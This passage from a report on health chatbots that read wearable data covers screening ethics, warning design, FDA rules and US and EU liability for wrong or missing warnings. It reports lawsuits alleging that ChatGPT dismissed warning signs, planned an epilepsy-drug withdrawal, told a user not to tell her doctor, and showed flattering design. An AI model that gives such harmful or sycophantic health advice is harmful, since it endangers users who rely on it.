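The treatment row is less reassuring than it looks. According to EBSCO, doctors typically recommend anticoagulants when the estimated risk of stroke reaches 2% a year. They estimate that risk with a points score. High blood pressure gives the 52-year-old one point, and women get another for their sex. At that level, American guidelines treat an anticoagulant as an option rather than a clear recommendation. If the 52-year-old has stopped taking blood pressure tablets, an assistant might reduce the person's risk of stroke more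 by asking about the tablets than by finding atrial fibrillation.

A health service that runs a screening program also pays for the follow-up tests, so it has a reason to avoid needless ones. A chatbot company can send a warning for almost nothing, while clinics, insurers and patients pay for the follow-up, a problem that Wilson and Jungner didn't have to consider.

On these criteria, a warning about possible high blood pressure is easier to justify than one about atrial fibrillation, because doctors largely agree on what to do next. The 52-year-old's weeks of irregular readings are still a good reason to suggest an ECG. Running the check by default on everyone of that age is much harder to justify.

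### The right not to know

Even a useful warning can be unwelcome. The Oviedo Convention, a 1997 Council of Europe treaty on medicine and human rights, gives people the right to know any information collected about their health. It adds that "the wishes of individuals not to be so informed shall be observed", although national law can make exceptions in the patient's interest. The United States and the United Kingdom have not ratified the treaty, so it does not bind them.

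Most practical experience with the right not to know about one's health risks comes from genetics. A laboratory that sequences a patient's genome to explain one illness can also find a mutation that causes another. In 2013, the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics recommended that laboratories doing such sequencing also look for harmful mutations in more than 50 genes and report them to the doctor who ordered the test. The genes were linked to serious conditions that doctors could help prevent or treat, such as inherited cancers. Patients who didn't want this information could only refuse the whole test. The College reasoned that the duty to prevent harm outweighed their preference. Many geneticists and ethicists objected, and in 2014 the College changed the policy to let patients opt out of the extra analysis before it took place.

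Laboratories deliberately looked for the genetic results that geneticists called "incidental findings". A health assistant's nightly check for irregular heartbeats is also deliberate, so the company cannot claim that it found a user's irregular pulse by accident, and it could have asked the user before running the check.

In other respects, the patient in the genetic case is better protected. A doctor orders the test, discusses it beforehand and sees the result first, so the doctor can judge whether it matters and arrange the next step, while the 52-year-old may get the news alone at 6 a.m. The College also limited its recommendation to a short list of genes and to mutations with strong evidence of harm. An assistant could raise almost anything, based on much weaker evidence. A genome barely changes, so a patient can decide once whether to be told. A watch collects new data every day, and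 a person who wanted no heart warnings at 52 may feel differently at 60.

A genetic risk may take decades to cause harm, but a very fast pulse with fainting can be an emergency, which is a reason to warn the user. Few people who decline news about long-term risks also mean to decline warnings about emergencies. An assistant could reasonably let users turn off warnings about future disease, while telling them at setup that it will still warn them about an apparent emergency.

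### How to design the notification

A company that decides to warn users can limit the harm by letting them opt in to each condition, which respects the right not to know. Users have to choose before the check runs, because asking "Would you like to hear about a possible heart problem?" after the software has found one reveals the finding. But people who never open the settings would get no warning, including some who would have wanted one. To reach them, the company could require a choice during setup and briefly explain what doctors can do about each condition.

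A severity threshold reduces overdiagnosis. *The impact of screening-detected atrial fibrillation and associated outcomes* reports that LOOP's doctors started anticoagulants after episodes of at least six minutes. A notification that required several hours would leave out many episodes of doubtful importance, but it would also miss short episodes in people for whom they matter, such as those who have already had a stroke. Watches already detect such short episodes poorly. In the Find-AF 2 Watch trial of patients with a recent stroke, detection depended largely on how long the episodes lasted and how long patients wore the watch (Uhe, 2026, *Smart Watches Detect Atrial Fibrillation After Stroke, Sensitivity Depends Episode Duration*). A health assistant could set a lower threshold for a user whose record shows a stroke, which a watch alone can't do.

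Requiring a second measurement filters out brief disturbances. *Wearable smartwatches for atrial fibrillation detection and burden estimation after ablation* models Apple's notification as a one-minute check every two hours. If one check shows atrial fibrillation, the software checks every 15 minutes and sends an alert when three out of five checks agree. Repeating the same optical reading won't catch an error that persists, such as one from a loose strap, so an ECG is better confirmation. Even so, in EQUAL, only 20 of the 37 patients whose watch ECG was first labeled atrial fibrillation turned out to have it. The user also has to record the ECG during the episode. If the irregular rhythm comes at night and the 52-year-old records a normal ECG at breakfast, they may wrongly conclude that nothing happened.

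Having a clinician check a result before the patient hears about it prevents much of the alarm. In EQUAL, patients sent their ECGs to two trained cardiac nurses, who reviewed them within 24 hours and took suspicious ones to a cardiologist. Patients got a phone call only if the cardiologist confirmed a problem. This takes a lot of work. With a median of 21 recordings per patient, the nurses probably reviewed more than 4,000 to find about 20 cases. Requiring a clinician also leaves out people without a doctor, who were one of the main reasons to send warnings.

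A warning that gives absolute numbers, including the chance that it is wrong, can prevent both panic and false certainty. "Five times the risk of stroke" sounds terrifying, but if someone's usual risk is 2 in 1,000 a year, it means 10 in 1,000. To write such a warning, the company needs to know the numbers, but the Apple and Fitbit studies leave so much doubt about a first irregular pulse notification that an honest message would have to give a wide range, which some users would find confusing.

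### The conflict with US rules

In the United States, the FDA's wellness policy lets a product it has not reviewed suggest seeing a professional about an unusual reading, but not name the disease. This rules out most of the better designs, because a message that gives the chance of atrial fibrillation has to name it, as does a settings page that lets users opt in to warnings about it. The FDA could treat that page as evidence that the product is intended to detect the disease. The company can avoid this by offering a single switch for "unusual readings", but then users cannot tell which warnings they are accepting or declining.

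A vague hint can also cause worry without giving the person much to act on. If the 52-year-old learns only that their readings are outside their usual range, they don't know whether to see a doctor this week or mention it at next year's checkup. The doctor may not know which test to order either.

There is a good reason to require review before a product can name a disease in its warnings. The review requires the company to measure how often its warnings are right, and a company that has never measured this can't honestly give users a figure. Letting unreviewed products name diseases would make their warnings clearer but no more accurate.

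With a chatbot, though, the 52-year-old will probably reply to the hint by asking, "What could it be?" If the assistant answers that the readings suggest atrial fibrillation, it has given the warning that the policy was meant to allow only after FDA review. If it refuses to answer, it has raised a worry without explaining it.

Companies can avoid this by using an FDA-authorized watch feature to detect and name the condition, so that the assistant only has to explain the result. Users could still turn off notifications for that condition. This approach works only for the few conditions with an authorized feature, and only for the people the feature is meant for.

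## Who is liable when the advice is wrong or the warning never comes?

An assistant can harm the 52-year-old by warning them, reassuring them or staying silent. In one scenario, it tells them that their pulse readings suggest atrial fibrillation. They don't have it, but a cardiologist investigates by threading a catheter into their heart, and it punctures the wall. In another, they ask about the readings, the assistant replies that a loose strap is the likely cause, and they have a stroke four months later. In the third, they never ask. The assistant has had the readings for weeks but sends no warning, and they have the same stroke.

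Injury law in the United States is mostly state law, so the outcome could depend on where the injured person lives. The main grounds for suing are negligence, product liability and consumer protection law.

### Negligence in the three versions

To win a negligence claim, the 52-year-old must prove that the company owed them a duty of reasonable care, that it breached that duty, and that the breach caused their injury.

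| | Did the company owe a duty? | Possible breach | Did the breach cause the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm, then a harmful procedure | Probably | Sending warnings without testing how often they are right | Disputed, because a doctor chose the procedure |
| False reassurance, then a stroke | Probably | Not asking about symptoms, or overlooking the high blood pressure | Only if treatment would probably have prevented the stroke |
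| Silence, then a stroke | Mainly if it offered to monitor the user | Not running a promised check, or withholding its result | As above, and the user may have to show that they relied on the check |

False alarms are not negligent in themselves, since every medical test produces some. A company would have a good defense if it had measured the accuracy of its warnings and told users how often they were wrong, but not if it had never tested them.

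The cardiologist's decision makes it harder to establish who caused the harm. Courts usually hold whoever acted first responsible for what others foreseeably do next, and it is easy to foresee that a doctor will follow up a heart warning. But putting a catheter into the heart without first recording an ECG would be such poor medicine that a court might blame the cardiologist alone.

The 52-year-old has a clearer complaint if the assistant gave false reassurance. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of injury law many courts follow, says that someone who carelessly gives false information can be liable if another person reasonably relies on it and gets hurt. Published tests of chatbots could help show carelessness. If researchers had already reported that a model missed emergencies, its maker would struggle to argue that it had no reason to check for the problem.

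It is harder to prove that a better answer would have prevented the stroke. Suppose, for illustration, that there was an 80% chance that the 52-year-old would otherwise have seen a doctor, an 80% chance that a heart monitor would have caught the atrial fibrillation, and a 75% chance that the doctor would have prescribed a blood thinner. If the drug prevents two out of three such strokes, the chance that a better answer would have prevented this one is 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.67, or about 32%. Courts normally require more than 50%. A jury might not multiply the numbers, but the company's lawyers would dispute each step.

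Some states let patients recover damages for a lost chance of a better outcome, which here could mean about 32% of the full amount. California does not, and the states that do have mostly applied the rule to medical malpractice, so it might not help a chatbot user.

### When does silence break a duty?

Americans generally have no legal duty to warn a stranger of danger, so the third version is the hardest for the 52-year-old to win, even though the readings were available the whole time.

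A company can take on a legal duty by offering to monitor a user's health. Under the American Law Institute's rule on voluntary undertakings, someone who takes on a service that protects another person's safety must perform it with reasonable care. They can be liable if their carelessness increases the risk or if the other person is harmed because they relied on the service. If a company advertises a nightly heart check and the 52-year-old stops taking their own pulse, the company could be negligent if the check fails. OpenAI writes only that ChatGPT "may" provide updates on new trends, which gives users much less to rely on.

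Liability would also depend on what the software did with the readings. If it never analyzed them, the company could argue that storing data is not monitoring. If it analyzed them and missed the pattern, the dispute would be about how good a reasonable check should be. If it detected probable atrial fibrillation and a setting blocked the message, the company would have the most trouble defending itself.

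In a very different case, over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has argued that it had no duty to warn. The company told a federal court that it could not have known what the shooter planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument would be weaker against the 52-year-old, because the person in danger is the user and the evidence is in data they chose to share.

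Under the rule on undertakings, a company that never checks anyone's pulse may face less legal risk than one whose check catches most cases but misses the rest, even though the second company's users are better off.

### Is a chatbot's advice a product?

In a strict product liability claim, the injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the company was careless. The defect can be a flaw in the design or a failure to warn about the product's dangers. In California, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the risks of the design outweigh its benefits.

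These rules apply only to products, and companies can argue that advice isn't one. The best-known case supporting that argument involves a book. In 1988, two mushroom enthusiasts became severely ill after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to choose which mushrooms to eat, as Sneed (1991) recounts in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*. Both needed liver transplants. The federal appeals court refused to let them sue the publisher. It held that the information in a book is not a product for strict liability purposes and that a publisher has no independent duty to check its books for accuracy, according to LexPlug's *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*.

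An AI company would have a weaker case for the same treatment. Putnam neither wrote nor edited the encyclopedia, whereas OpenAI's own software writes each reply. The book also gave every reader the same text and left them to apply it, while a health assistant applies medical knowledge to one person's data. The court distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. An assistant that interprets pulse readings is more like those charts than like a mushroom guide. The court also suggested that software that fails to do its job might be a product.

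The leading case on the other side is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a mother sued the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let most of the claims proceed. She held that the app is a product to the extent that the claims arise from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", as quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

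Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) says *Garcia* applied the reasoning from earlier social media cases to a chatbot, looking at how the platform works instead of asking whether software can ever be a product. The legal scholar Eric Goldman was more skeptical, warning in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like this one may give plaintiffs false hope. The ruling only allowed the case to continue, and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning.

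If other courts follow *Garcia*, the 52-year-old's lawyers would have to describe the error as a fault in the software, because the statement "Your pulse looks harmless" would fall under the exception for ideas. They could argue that the reply was wrong because of a design choice, such as software that did not retrieve the blood pressure diagnosis or a model that the company had not trained to ask about faintness before reassuring someone. But almost any bad sentence from a language model results from how somebody built it, so a court that accepted every such argument would leave little of the exception.

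### The companies' defenses

Section 230, a 1996 federal law, protects websites from most liability for what other people post. It covers information "provided by another", but a chatbot writes its own replies. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that the law would not protect AI-generated content. It might still cover an error that the assistant copied word for word from the clinic's record. Character Technologies did not raise Section 230 as a defense when it asked Conway to dismiss *Garcia*.

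The company relied on free speech instead. Conway was not prepared, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment. The same dispute has come up over the Florida State shooting, where a victim's widow has argued that OpenAI cannot use the First Amendment as a defense, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

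Companies also use their terms of use to limit liability. OpenAI's U.S. terms have capped what it owes a user at $100 or the fees the user paid in the past year, whichever is more, and have sent most disputes to private arbitration. Courts are unlikely to enforce the cap if wrong advice or a missed warning leads to a stroke. They generally do not let a seller use a contract to avoid strict liability when a defective product injures a consumer, and in 1963 California's Supreme Court refused to enforce a release from negligence liability that a hospital required its patients to sign. The arbitration clause could matter more, because it can keep a claim away from a jury and out of public view.

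A disclaimer can also serve as a warning. If ChatGPT showed the 52-year-old a clear warning that it could miss heart disease, a failure-to-warn claim would be weaker. A general statement about possible mistakes is much less useful as a warning, particularly when the reply above it sounds certain.

The company could then blame the user for not seeing a doctor, or for not mentioning that they had felt faint. The effect of this depends heavily on the state. Suppose a jury sets the damages at $1 million and finds the 52-year-old 60% to blame:

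| Where the negligence claim is brought | What the 52-year-old receives |
|---|---|
| California, which reduces damages by the user's share of the blame | $400,000 |
| Texas, which bars anyone more than half to blame | Nothing |
| North Carolina, where almost any fault by the user bars the claim | Nothing, even at 5% |

It is hard to blame users for a mistake the product encouraged. If someone asks the assistant whether to worry, is told not to, and stays home, they have done roughly what the assistant led them to do.

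Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it or that the user was at fault. The law may matter most for agents, because their makers could otherwise argue that nobody at the company chose what the software did.

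### When FDA review blocks a lawsuit

Federal law sometimes blocks state injury claims over medical devices, an effect called pre-emption. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that FDA approval, the strict review for the riskiest devices, blocks claims that would impose requirements different from the FDA's own. Patients can still sue if the maker broke the FDA's requirements.

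FDA clearance usually gives no such protection. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court let claims over a cleared pacemaker part proceed because the FDA had mainly checked whether the part was equivalent to an older one. So if Apple's cleared hypertension notification failed to detect a user's high blood pressure, the user could normally sue, although Apple could point out that it had disclosed how many cases the feature misses.

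Detailed federal rules for a type of device can change this. In 1997, a federal appeals court blocked a failure-to-warn claim over tampons because the FDA had specified what the label must include. The FDA also set specific requirements for irregular pulse notifications when it authorized Apple's in 2018, so Apple might argue that a state court cannot demand a different warning.

A company cannot make that argument for a chatbot that the FDA has never reviewed. The agency's wellness policy spares a company the device requirements, but it does not protect the company from lawsuits. If OpenAI's Health feature is not a medical device, as OpenAI maintains, the company has no federal device requirements that it could claim override state law.

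The 52-year-old could not sue just because the company skipped FDA review, since only the government can enforce the device statute. They would need an ordinary state-law claim, and some courts might accept the missing review as evidence of carelessness.

### The lawsuits over ChatGPT's health advice

Several people and families sued OpenAI in 2026 over health advice from ChatGPT. Everything in this table is an allegation.

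| Case | What ChatGPT allegedly did | Alleged result |
|---|---|---|
| Samuel Nelson, filed in May | Recommended taking Xanax with kratom, a herbal drug | A fatal overdose |
| Scott Winters, filed in July | Told him to rest in a recliner and dismissed warning signs | Blood clots in both lungs |
| Bowen Wan, filed in October | Planned her withdrawal from an epilepsy drug | Her death |

The case closest to the second version of the 52-year-old's story is that of Winters, a 55-year-old pastor from Florida with no connection to the mushroom case of a similar name. He uploaded X-rays and lab results to ChatGPT, which was then running GPT-4o. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT diagnosed him with dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as heart rate. His lawyers say it advised him to limit his movement and treated his dizzy spells as not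 yet serious. Hours before he collapsed in July 2025, he told ChatGPT about tenderness in his groin, and it allegedly replied that this was "not something dangerous".

Winters may find it easier to prove causation than the 52-year-old would, because he alleges that the advice to stay still helped cause the clots. He therefore does not have to rely only on what treatment a doctor might have given him. His lawyers say his doctors thought immobility was the likely cause.

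His complaint uses most of the available legal theories, including strict liability and negligence claims for both design and failure to warn. The alleged design defects include flattery, a humanlike manner, stored memories, and having no way to end a conversation during a medical crisis. His lawyers call the line "ChatGPT-4o can make mistakes" a meager warning. They also apply the rule on voluntary undertakings to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that he personally took over safety work before GPT-4o's release and cut it short.

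The complaint also describes an exchange that helps OpenAI. In October 2024, ChatGPT told Winters to consult a health care provider about a numb thigh. His lawyers argue that such advice became rarer as the conversations got longer. If the chat logs show that pattern, the problem would be one of design. OpenAI says the chatbot is not intended to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*.

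Wan, who lived in Seattle, had taken the epilepsy drug lamotrigine for years. She was losing her job and feared that problems with her memory and speech would make it hard to find another, so she asked ChatGPT for help reducing her dose. WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman’s death* (2026) reports that ChatGPT allegedly planned a withdrawal over about 25 days, later sped it up, described her symptoms as part of recovery and at one point advised her not to tell her doctor. She died on February 12, and the medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy.

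Chat logs show that Wan raised concerns about the withdrawal at least 158 times, and that ChatGPT only occasionally told her to talk to her doctors. OpenAI could argue that she knew the danger and went ahead. Her family can answer that she repeatedly checked with ChatGPT, which kept telling her to continue. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that her parents also accuse OpenAI of effectively practicing medicine without a license.

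In the Nelson case, ChatGPT allegedly suggested Xanax unprompted after Nelson, a college student, said kratom had made him nauseous, according to Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose*. ChatGPT also allegedly suggested Benadryl as an optional addition, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026). In another lawsuit, a man alleges that unlicensed medical advice from ChatGPT led to a mental health crisis (CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*).

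None of these cases seems to have reached a verdict. None is reported to involve a connected medical record or a watch, though Winters wants the court to make OpenAI suspend ChatGPT's Health feature until independent auditors find it safe.

### State lawsuits and chatbots that pose as doctors

The eight attorneys general who sued OpenAI on October 14 over its safety claims include dangerous medical advice among the alleged harms, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Their task is easier in one respect, because a state can often win a consumer protection case by showing that a company misled the public, without proving that a particular answer caused a particular stroke.

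Florida had already sued in June, relying on its law against deceptive and unfair practices. Texas sued later in October over what it calls harmful advice (Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). Any fines would normally go to the states. An injured user can sometimes bring a consumer protection claim too, but California's main unfair competition law, which Winters uses, offers refunds and court orders, not compensation for an injury.

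States can also enforce their licensing laws. On May 1, Pennsylvania asked a court to stop Character Technologies from practicing medicine unlawfully. A main allegation was that a chatbot had given a false medical license number. Under the statute quoted in the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), the state does not have to show that anyone was injured. A reporter then found that characters on five other websites also gave false Pennsylvania license numbers when prompted (White, 2026, *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors*).

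California addressed this problem with AB 489, which took effect in January 2026. The law bars AI systems from using terms, in their advertising or functions, that imply a licensed health professional is providing the care or advice, and the state's licensing boards can enforce the ban. It does not prohibit medical advice from a system that is clearly a chatbot. An assistant that introduced itself to the 52-year-old as a cardiologist would break the law, but one that called their pulse harmless without implying it was a licensed professional probably would not.

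Winters' lawyers argue that ChatGPT's confident clinical tone was enough to violate AB 489, and that the violation creates a presumption of negligence. This looks like one of their weaker claims, because Winters collapsed in July 2025, almost six months before the law took effect, and because ChatGPT could sound confident without passing as a human doctor. They also cite California's older ban on practicing medicine without a license, which was at least in effect at the time.

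People who win a lawsuit may still not be compensated if the company cannot pay. Character Technologies was in bankruptcy by October, when 40 attorneys general filed a notice asking for consumer protections in any sale (Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026)). OpenAI is far larger, but a small company that builds a health assistant on someone else's model could also go bankrupt.

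### The new European rules

The European Union is about to settle part of the American argument by statute. Its new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defects regardless of fault. That harm can include psychological harm, according to LexBlog's *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (2025). The rules apply to products placed on the market from December 9, 2026. A substantial modification can count as a new product, so a company that replaces an older assistant's model after that date may bring the assistant under the new rules.

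The directive still distinguishes software from information. Under one of its recitals, information, such as the content of e-books, is not a product. The EU's Court of Justice drew a similar distinction in 2021, in a case about an Austrian newspaper that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a painful skin reaction, but the Court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot company could cite that case, and the 52-year-old could reply that the chatbot, unlike a newspaper, analyzes its user's pulse.

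The directive is more generous than US law to someone harmed because a warning never came. When a product is meant to prevent damage, courts deciding whether it is defective must consider whether it failed to do so. If a company sells a nightly check for atrial fibrillation and it misses weeks of clear signs, that failure counts as evidence of a defect, much as it would for a smoke alarm that didn't sound in a fire. This argument would be harder to make against a general chatbot that was never offered as a monitoring tool.

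An injured person also gets help with proof. If the 52-year-old presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results and records of the data the model received. The court presumes that the product was defective if the company refuses, or if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. A company that sold the nightly check without the review that EU device law requires could therefore start the case with its product presumed defective.

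When technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect, a causal link or both if the person shows that what is to be presumed is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions. The presumptions should help with questions about why a model wrote what it did. They may help less with whether a blood thinner would have prevented the stroke, a question that doctors and courts have handled for decades without AI.

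The EU countries have to write the directive into national law, and many are late. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), lawyers who defend companies in such cases, counted only three that had finished by September:

| Status in September 2026 | Countries |
|---|---|
| Adopted | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
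| First steps taken | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Germany's parliament passed the law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), and Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, reports that the German rules will cover apps and AI from December 9. Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by December 4 (Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*). If a country misses the deadline, people there generally cannot sue a private company under the directive itself, but national courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive where they can.

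National versions will also differ. Finland and Sweden plan to drop the word "excessive" from the rule on difficulties of proof, which could make the presumptions easier to use. Lanphear and colleagues expect such differences to influence where people sue.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have made it easier to prove fault and causation in negligence cases involving AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. The withdrawal matters most for claims that product liability does not cover, such as those against a clinic that used an AI system carelessly or those over advice that a court classifies as mere information.

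Northern Ireland also has to implement the new directive, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*. Great Britain keeps its Consumer Protection Act 1987, which imposes strict liability for defective products but was not written for software. The Law Commission of England and Wales has been reviewing the Act. Until Parliament changes it, a user in Liverpool may have to prove negligence over a chatbot error, while a user in Belfast could rely on strict liability for the same error.

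### The doctor who receives the assistant's output

Suppose the 52-year-old brings a 40-page printout from the assistant to a routine appointment. The first page mentions possible atrial fibrillation, and the rest is mostly sleep scores. The doctor already has a duty of care because the 52-year-old is a patient. That duty requires the doctor to do what a reasonably careful doctor would do in the same situation, but American courts have given little specific guidance on how it applies to documents that a patient's chatbot wrote.

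A careful doctor probably does not have to read 40 pages of sleep scores in a 15-minute appointment. But once the patient points to a possible heart problem, the doctor can't safely ignore it just because a chatbot raised it. They should ask about symptoms such as faintness, feel the pulse, and order an ECG or a longer recording if the patient's account is consistent with a heart problem. If they decide that no test is needed, a short note of the reason would help the next doctor and their own legal defense.

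Acting on the printout alone would be just as risky. The EQUAL trial found that a watch's first label of atrial fibrillation is often wrong, so a doctor who prescribed a blood thinner without checking the diagnosis could be liable for a serious bleed. In the false-alarm scenario, the cardiologist's best defense would be an ECG or other test result that justified the catheter.

A reassuring summary from the assistant could mislead a doctor too. If it leaves out the irregular readings, a doctor who uses it instead of taking a history may never ask about them. The Federation of State Medical Boards took the position in 2024 that doctors remain responsible for the care they give when they use AI tools. It would be strange to expect them to check a tool less carefully when the patient chose it and the clinic has never tested it.

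The duty grows when a clinic invites patients to send data between appointments. Like a company that advertises a nightly heart check, the clinic may then have undertaken to watch for danger, and leaving an alert unread for three weeks could be negligent. *AI in Health Care*, from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, uses the Winters lawsuit to urge health care organizations to review how they escalate urgent problems. For patient data, that means deciding who reads the messages and how quickly, and telling patients plainly if nobody reads them at night or on weekends.

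If the assistant and the doctor both miss the atrial fibrillation, a jury can divide the blame between them. The 52-year-old's lawyers may prefer to put more of it on the company, because California limits what patients can recover from doctors for pain and suffering, and that limit was written for licensed health care providers, not chatbot companies. In 2026, the limit is $470,000 in most malpractice cases where the patient survives.
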